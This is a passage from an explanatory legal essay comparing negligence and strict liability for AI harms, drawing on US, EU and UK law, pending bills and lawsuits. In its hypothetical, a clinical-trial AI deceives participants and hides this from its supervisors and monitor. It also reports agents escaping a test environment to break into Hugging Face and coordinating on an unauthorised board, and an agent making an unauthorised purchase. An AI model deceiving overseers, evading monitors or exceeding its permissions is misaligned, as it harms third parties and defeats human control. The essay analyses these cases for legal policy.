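American product liability combines strict liability with negligence. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a badly made copy of a sound design even if its factory was careful, but this rule seldom applies to software, because every copy has the same flaws. When the design itself is at issue, many courts weigh its risks against its benefits, much as they would in a negligence case. The repair agent would pass that test because its developer took every worthwhile precaution.

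Other courts ask whether the product was as safe as consumers expect. Suppose 20 of the 50 cents of expected harm come from failures that nobody would expect from a sound repair tool. The developer would pay 20 cents and keep 10, so it would go on running the agent but have more reason to eliminate those failures.

Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for egregious malfunctions, such as a chatbot that confirms a psychotic user's delusions. Such behaviour is strong evidence of carelessness, so the rule would seldom make a careful developer pay. But product liability covers only what someone has sold or distributed. If a company uses a model only for its own research and the model escapes and does damage, the victims would need another kind of claim.

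### Misuse by strangers

Ramakrishnan imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. Another model makes email so easy to send that a criminal can spread malicious software to many more computers. If developers were strictly liable for all misuse, the developers of both models would have to pay. He doubts any court would accept this.

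A narrower rule would impose strict liability only for abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. Courts have generally refused to apply this kind of liability to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns. Legislatures could change that, but they would have to decide which capabilities count. A model that can attack a power grid by itself might qualify. It is less clear whether a model that finds flaws in complicated code should qualify, or one that finds them only in simple code. Such models may also help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Ramakrishnan thinks the only sensible way to decide is to weigh how much danger each capability creates, which courts already do in negligence cases.

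People who use AI to carry out an attack usually can't pay for the harm they cause. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that terrorists who used AI to build a weapon would owe damages, but this would not deter them, and courts could seize few of their assets. Someone who can pay, such as the developer, therefore needs a reason to prevent the attack. Negligence gives the developer a reason to adopt known safeguards, provided that courts recognise a duty to guard against misuse. Strict liability would also make the developer pay for attacks that got past good safeguards. That would encourage it to develop better safeguards, but also to withhold abilities that most people use harmlessly.

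### Uncertain causes

The patient's family could lose a negligence case even against a plainly careless developer if the precaution missing from the hospital agent would probably not have saved him. Under strict liability, they would need to prove only that the agent's mistake killed him. Weil considers this a major advantage of strict liability, since developers often can't explain why a model behaved as it did.

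Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement to prove causation when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court said that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the negligence caused it. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not try to rescue a sailor who had last been seen more than five hours before anyone missed him. Nobody could show that a search would have found him alive, but the appeals court held the shipowner liable for full damages.

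These cases help the hospital patient's family, though they depend on judges' willingness to relax the ordinary rule. Under strict liability, a cyberattack victim would still have to prove which model the attackers used. That is harder if the attackers downloaded the model, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can keep records of how people use it. A developer worried about lawsuits therefore has a reason to release the model for download, even though misuse is then harder to stop. Under negligence it has the same incentive, but a court might decide that releasing the model this way was careless.

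### Harms too large to pay for

A developer cannot pay more in damages than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets can choose among three safety programmes for a model that might cause $200 billion of damage. In the table, the developer's expected cost is its safety spending plus the average loss of its own assets. The negligence column assumes that courts accept the advanced programme as reasonable care.

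| Safety programme | Spending | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected cost, strict liability | Developer's expected cost, negligence | Expected cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
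| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

The developer does best with the basic programme under strict liability, but chooses the advanced one under negligence because spending $50 million frees it from liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's argument that negligence gives better incentives when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. He adds that company lawyers can then tell their bosses that good safety practices might save the firm.

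But the comprehensive programme is best overall, and a court that used the Hand formula would require it, since another $150 million would prevent $800 million of expected harm. The developer would then go back to the basic programme, because complying would cost $200 million and ignoring the standard would cost an average of $60 million. Even with no precautions, the developer's average loss is only $100 million, so damages paid after a catastrophe can't make it worth spending $200 million under either rule.

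Ramakrishnan warns that after a catastrophe, a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might take larger risks in the hope of earning enough to survive, because it has little left to lose.

### Paying for near misses

Weil's solution is to make developers pay for the risk of catastrophe before one happens. In his example, a company uses an AI system to run a clinical trial of a risky drug. The system can't recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into joining, and hides this from its human supervisors and another AI system that monitors it. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm.

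The ordinary damages come to $10 million. But a system that deceives its supervisors might have done something much worse. Suppose the jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $2 billion, so Weil would give each participant another $20 million in punitive damages (damages beyond compensation).

American courts usually require malice or recklessness for punitive damages and dislike awards many times larger than the harm. This award would be 200 times the harm. Weil thinks that state courts or legislatures could change these rules. The 0.2% would also be very hard to estimate, and if the jury chose 0.02% instead, the punitive award would fall to $200 million. Weil replies that regulators have to make similar estimates before they have seen how the system fails.

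The $2 billion also matches the risk only if using the system was certain to produce a near miss. If only one such system in ten would reveal its dishonesty through a near miss, developers would expect to pay $200 million on average for a $2 billion risk. To make up the difference, the court would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer after all.

Developers could also respond by training away the small, visible failures and leaving the rare, disastrous ones. Weil concedes this danger, and would allow these punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the larger risk.

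### What insurance can add

An insurer has its own money at stake and may be more cautious than a developer racing its competitors. Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gained dangerous capabilities. A developer could not release a model unless it found affordable insurance or raised enough capital to cover itself. Weil admits that this is partly regulation.

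Suppose the $5 billion developer is strictly liable and must carry $50 billion of insurance, at a premium equal to the insurer's average payout. Including the premium, its expected cost is $560 million with the basic programme, $325 million with the advanced one and $255 million with the comprehensive one. It now chooses the comprehensive programme, although the insurance would pay for only a quarter of the damage.

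This works only if the insurer can tell a 0.5% risk from a 0.1% risk. If it charges the same premium whatever the developer does, the basic programme is again the cheapest option for the developer. Car insurers can set prices from millions of past accidents, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Weil and colleagues also warn that many products may depend on the same few models, so one fault could lead to claims involving all those products at once. The largest losses may be more than any insurer could cover.

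The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 dealt with this for nuclear power by requiring operators to buy insurance and capping their liability, which left the public to bear the rest of the risk. Weil rejects this approach for AI. He argues that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, whereas AI developers still need every incentive to learn how to make their systems safe.

At the other extreme, some losses are too small for anyone to sue over. In February 2025, OpenAI's agent Operator spent $31.43 of a *Washington Post* reporter's money on eggs without his permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses no-fault compensation, which would pay people like him quickly without deciding who was to blame. If developers funded it, each would have to contribute more when its agents made more mistakes, or it would have little reason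 to prevent them.

### The danger of finding out

If a developer studies whether its chatbot makes delusions worse, a victim's lawyer could use bad results to show that the chatbot causes harm and that the developer knew, which could lead to punitive damages. A good safety study may help the developer show that it was careful, but Ramakrishnan fears that a self-interested company will often prefer not to do one.

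Switching to strict liability would not solve this. The developer's knowledge would matter less, but evidence that the chatbot causes harm would become more damaging, because the victim would need little else to win. The problem is especially serious for AI because most leading experts and the newest models are inside the companies. If the companies don't investigate the risks, few others can.

Haykel describes a possible trade in which companies would receive immunity from lawsuits in return for outside audits and public disclosure. Companies could then be more open, but victims might lose their claims. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could instead increase damages when a developer failed to investigate harm, disclose it, or hire independent evaluators. Directors and officers might also have to pay personally after a catastrophe. He doubts that even these measures would be enough,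 since they also take effect only after someone has been hurt and won a lawsuit.

He therefore concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce risks before they cause harm, and must give government officials or independent experts the power to check that they do. In September 2024 he had argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed regulation might be premature and that the law should rely on tort for the time being, but by 2026 he thought that highly dangerous capabilities were emerging.

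Weil still prefers to rely mainly on liability. He argues that regulators understand the technology less well than companies do, and are good at enforcing established practices but bad at getting companies to look for new ones. This objection is strong against detailed rules on how to build a model, but weaker against a duty to run tests and show outsiders the results, because a regulator can demand a study without knowing what it will find. A regulator could also order the $5 billion developer to adopt the comprehensive programme, which the threat of a lawsuit would never lead it to do.

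## What have legislatures and courts chosen so far?

Legislatures have mostly left the choice between negligence and strict liability to the courts. By early December 2026, California had given the largest AI developers fixed duties to write safety plans and report incidents, but people harmed by AI still had to sue under ordinary tort law. Congress had passed none of the liability bills before it. The European Union had extended strict product liability to software.

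### California takes away an excuse

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from defending a claim by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, mentions cases in which AI coaxed children into self-harm or suicide (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

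AB 316 creates no new kind of claim, so victims still rely on existing law. That includes the rule, quoted in the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, that people are responsible for injuries caused by their "want of ordinary care or skill". So California has kept reasonable care as its basic test. Defendants can still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or entities.

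The developer of the hospital scheduling agent could not argue to a California jury that the agent acted on its own, but it could use much the same facts to argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". How narrow it is in practice will depend on how strictly judges distinguish between the two arguments.

AB 316 may matter more when jurors divide the loss. Defendants can point to the fault of another "person or entity", but an AI agent is presumably neither. In the bank-hacking calculation, treating the agent as a separate party gave it 59% of the blame, which could have let the victim recover only 41% of the loss. AB 316 seems to rule out treating the agent that way. It also covers users, so the operator of the coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in a post could not defend themselves by saying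 the agent wrote it on its own.

### The reasonable-care duty that California rejected

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The state's attorney general could have sued developers that did not. An earlier draft required "reasonable assurance" of safety, but Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, changed this to reasonable care after AI companies objected. Tort law already required reasonable care, at least where a developer owed the victim a duty.

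Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them. It would have imposed strict requirements on a large model even for trivial tasks, but would not have covered a small model doing dangerous work.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which replaced the duty of care with more specific duties. The main ones apply to developers that train models above a set amount of computing power and have annual revenue of more than $500 million. These developers must:

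- publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and follow it
- publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it
- tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger
- protect employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks

The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. Victims get no new right to sue.

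Suppose a developer releases a model without letting outside experts test whether it can help make a biological weapon. If the developer's framework promised those tests, the developer has broken SB 53 even if nobody is hurt. If the framework never mentioned them, the attorney general has little to enforce. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could still have argued that a careful developer would have done the tests. Compliance with SB 53 is easier to check, but each company writes much of its own rules.

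### Congress and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), OpenAI reported that the agents were its own and had escaped from a test environment meant to be isolated. The evaluator METR later found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. More than 1,200 had used an unauthorised message board to coordinate it.

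The break-in is a hard case for existing law. Product liability would probably not apply, because Hugging Face was an outsider and OpenAI was still testing the models. Hugging Face could sue in negligence for a failure to isolate the test properly, but it might lose if its losses were purely financial. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acted alone. Weil warns in the same article that current law might hold nobody responsible when an agent does something that would be criminal if a person did it. This warning describes this sort of break-in fairly well, but it is too broad for cases of bodily injury, where a victim can sue a careless developer.

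The Trump administration prefers to rely on existing liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Taken literally, his statement describes strict liability, but under the existing law he defends, creators are mostly liable only if they were careless. Legal precedents give little guidance on who pays for a rogue agent's damage or how careful its developer has to be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

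Several proposals in Congress would adopt some form of reasonable care standard. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy want developers to be liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Their bill provides for civil and criminal liability and also covers the people who operate agents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft from March, would create a duty to prevent foreseeable harm (Barnes & Thornburg, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* would create a federal product liability claim against developers and deployers on grounds such as bad design and missing warnings.

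Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October, according to Targeted News Service. The draft would impose strict liability, so developers would have to pay for harm caused by their agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the draft is meant to make it easier for third parties to sue.

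The SAFE AI Act would combine liability with regulation. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline in November and a discussion draft on 2 December. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write that the draft would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). They don't mention any requirement that the developer was careless, so this looks like strict liability. Models would also have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block dangerous releases. Two other bills focus on that kind of oversight. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer released an advanced model, while Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards.

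The table applies the proposals to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in. None of them was law when it happened.

| Proposal | Type | Would the developer have to compensate the victim? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability, mostly based on reasonable care | Probably not, if it was only testing the models |
| Trump America AI Act | Reasonable care | Yes, if the escape was foreseeable and it did too little to prevent it |
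| Hawley–Murphy bill | Reasonable care | Yes, if it had not put reasonable limits on the models' hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability | Probably, however careful it had been |
| SAFE AI Act | Apparently strict liability, plus fixed duties | Probably, because the attack was unintended |
| MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts | Fixed duties | Probably not, because they mainly regulate testing and release |

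If the SAFE AI Act passes, developers' liability will depend heavily on how the word "unintended" is read. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to rob a bank's customers, which the developer never intended. If only the developer's intention counts, the developer would be liable for almost all misuse of its models, the result that Ramakrishnan doubts any court would accept. If "unintended" means that nobody intended the action, the liability covers agents that act on their own and leaves misuse to negligence law. The second reading seems more sensible, and it would still cover a break-in by escaped agents.

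The limit to third parties would exclude Sebastian Heyneman, whose agent bought a sponsorship while he slept. He was the user, so he would need another kind of claim. A user can at least negotiate a contract with the provider or decide not to use the agent, whereas Hugging Face had no such choice.

Meeting government safety standards might not protect a developer from these claims. Courts already treat most safety statutes as a minimum, but if the liability is strict, even a developer that went well beyond the minimum would have to pay for an attack.

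The RISE Act of 2025 took the opposite approach. It would have protected developers from some lawsuits if they published their models' training data, test methods, instructions and known failures. They would have lost that protection if they acted recklessly or took more than 30 days to update the documents, according to VentureBeat. A developer that was careless but not reckless could therefore have kept it. Doctors and lawyers would have remained responsible for their own use of AI. Some patients would have had no claim against anyone, because a careful doctor may be unable to spot a model's mistake even after reading its documentation.

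Congress has also changed its position on overriding state AI laws. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risks, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies with a provision overriding state AI laws. But Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three main bills now under consideration overrides stronger state laws. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling". Even if the act passed soon, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

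### Europe drops fault and keeps defects

The European Commission proposed two directives on AI liability in September 2022. One of them, the AI Liability Directive, would have kept fault as the basis for claims while making fault easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. Courts could also have presumed that a company's breach of duty influenced what the AI did, if the victim proved the breach, the duty was meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred, and the influence was reasonably likely.

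The hospital patient's family would ordinarily lose on causation if the missing instruction had only a one-in-three chance of saving him. The presumption would have helped them at first, but the developer could have rebutted it by rerunning the agent.

The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims in Europe therefore still depend on each country's own law.

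The other proposal became the new Product Liability Directive, which replaces a 1985 law. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it expressly counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It exempts free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. A model released before that date stays under the old law, though a later update that changes it substantially can bring it under the new one.

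Victims must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how people can be expected to use the product, whether it can keep learning after its release and how it interacts with other products. A product isn't defective merely because a better one exists, so a patient could not win just by showing that the model used on her misses four tumours in a hundred and a rival model misses two.

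A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the defendant disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. Courts must then presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence
- the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of damage
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or foreseeable use

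If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, courts also presume causation. In technically complex cases, they presume defect or causation if the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove but shows that it is likely. This would add little in an English or American court, where "more likely than not" is already the usual standard, but it helps more in countries such as Germany, where judges normally have to be fully convinced. Defendants can rebut all these presumptions.

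The hospital patient's family would be in a much better position under these rules than in an American negligence case. They could ask for the agent's logs and test results, and if the developer refused, the court would presume a defect. The directive's presumption for obvious malfunctions resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal, except that he would let a jury infer carelessness and the directive does not require carelessness at all.

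But manufacturers keep a defence that brings back some of the arguments about foreseeability. They are not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced knowledge available, so a developer cannot defend itself by showing that it followed common industry practice. Countries can remove this defence for some products. A developer also remains responsible for defects in updates it controls, and for failing to provide updates needed to keep the product safe.

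The directive leaves out many of the harms that AI agents have caused. Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for bodily injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property or lost data. PocketOS, as a company, could not use it to recover the cost of its deleted database. Heyneman could not claim either, because the loss was purely financial. The software maintainer would have a claim only if the attack on him caused a medically recognised psychological injury. Strict liability in Europe therefore covers the physical accidents for which negligence law already provides some remedy, but not most of the losses that negligence law misses.

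### England and Wales

In January 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce issued a draft statement on liability for AI harms for consultation. The draft relies mainly on ordinary negligence, so its basic standard is reasonable care.

English law also imposes strict liability for defective products, under the Consumer Protection Act 1987. That Act implemented the European directive that the EU is now replacing, and it was written for physical goods. A driverless car is clearly a product, but an agent that someone uses over the internet may not be. The Law Commission is reviewing the Act.

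A separate law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, covers compensation for crashes. If an insured automated vehicle causes a crash while driving itself, the insurer must pay the victim, who does not have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. Britain therefore uses the standard of a careful and competent driver to decide which vehicles may drive themselves, not whether insurers must pay crash victims.

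### Three American lawsuits

American courts have started to apply product liability to AI, usually in cases where the claimants also allege negligence. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the maker of the chatbot app Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of her claims, including negligence. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* explains that the judge accepted that the app could be a product because Garcia complained about its design, not the ideas it expressed.

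The court ruled only on whether the case could go ahead, so nobody decided whether the app was defective or the company careless. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. Other judges can follow the reasoning, but no appeal court reviewed it.

Adam Raine's parents sued OpenAI in a California court in August 2025, claiming strict product liability and negligence. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the allegation that OpenAI squeezed its safety testing into a week is central to the negligence claim. The product claims depend mainly on whether ChatGPT's design was defective and whether OpenAI adequately warned users. The design could be defective or the warnings inadequate even after a year of testing. OpenAI denied liability in November 2025, arguing that Adam had misused ChatGPT and that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. AB 316 does not bar arguments like these, because they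 concern the user's conduct and do not blame the model's autonomy.

On 1 August 2025 the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* assigned 67% of the fault for a fatal crash to the driver and 33% to Tesla. The claims against Tesla were for defective design and failure to warn. The driver was using Tesla's Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. His car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, who were both standing beside it.

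The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million, and Tesla had to pay only its own share:

0.33 × $129 million ≈ $42.6 million

The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, for a total of about $243 million. In Florida, punitive damages require at least gross negligence, so although the claims were for strict product liability, more than four fifths of the award depended on the jury's opinion of how Tesla had behaved. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026.

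The split between Tesla and the driver is also consistent with Awad and colleagues' finding that people blame the human more when a human and a machine share the driving and both make mistakes. But this driver had his foot on the accelerator and was not watching the road, so jurors had good reason to blame him even without that tendency. The verdict is a poor guide to cases about fully autonomous agents, because Autopilot required an attentive driver and in those cases no person will have been in control.

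The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics whose work often influences American courts, started a project on civil liability for AI in October 2024. It chose to write principles, which recommend what the law should be, rather than a Restatement, which mainly organises what courts have already decided. Courts have not yet decided enough cases about AI agents for a Restatement.
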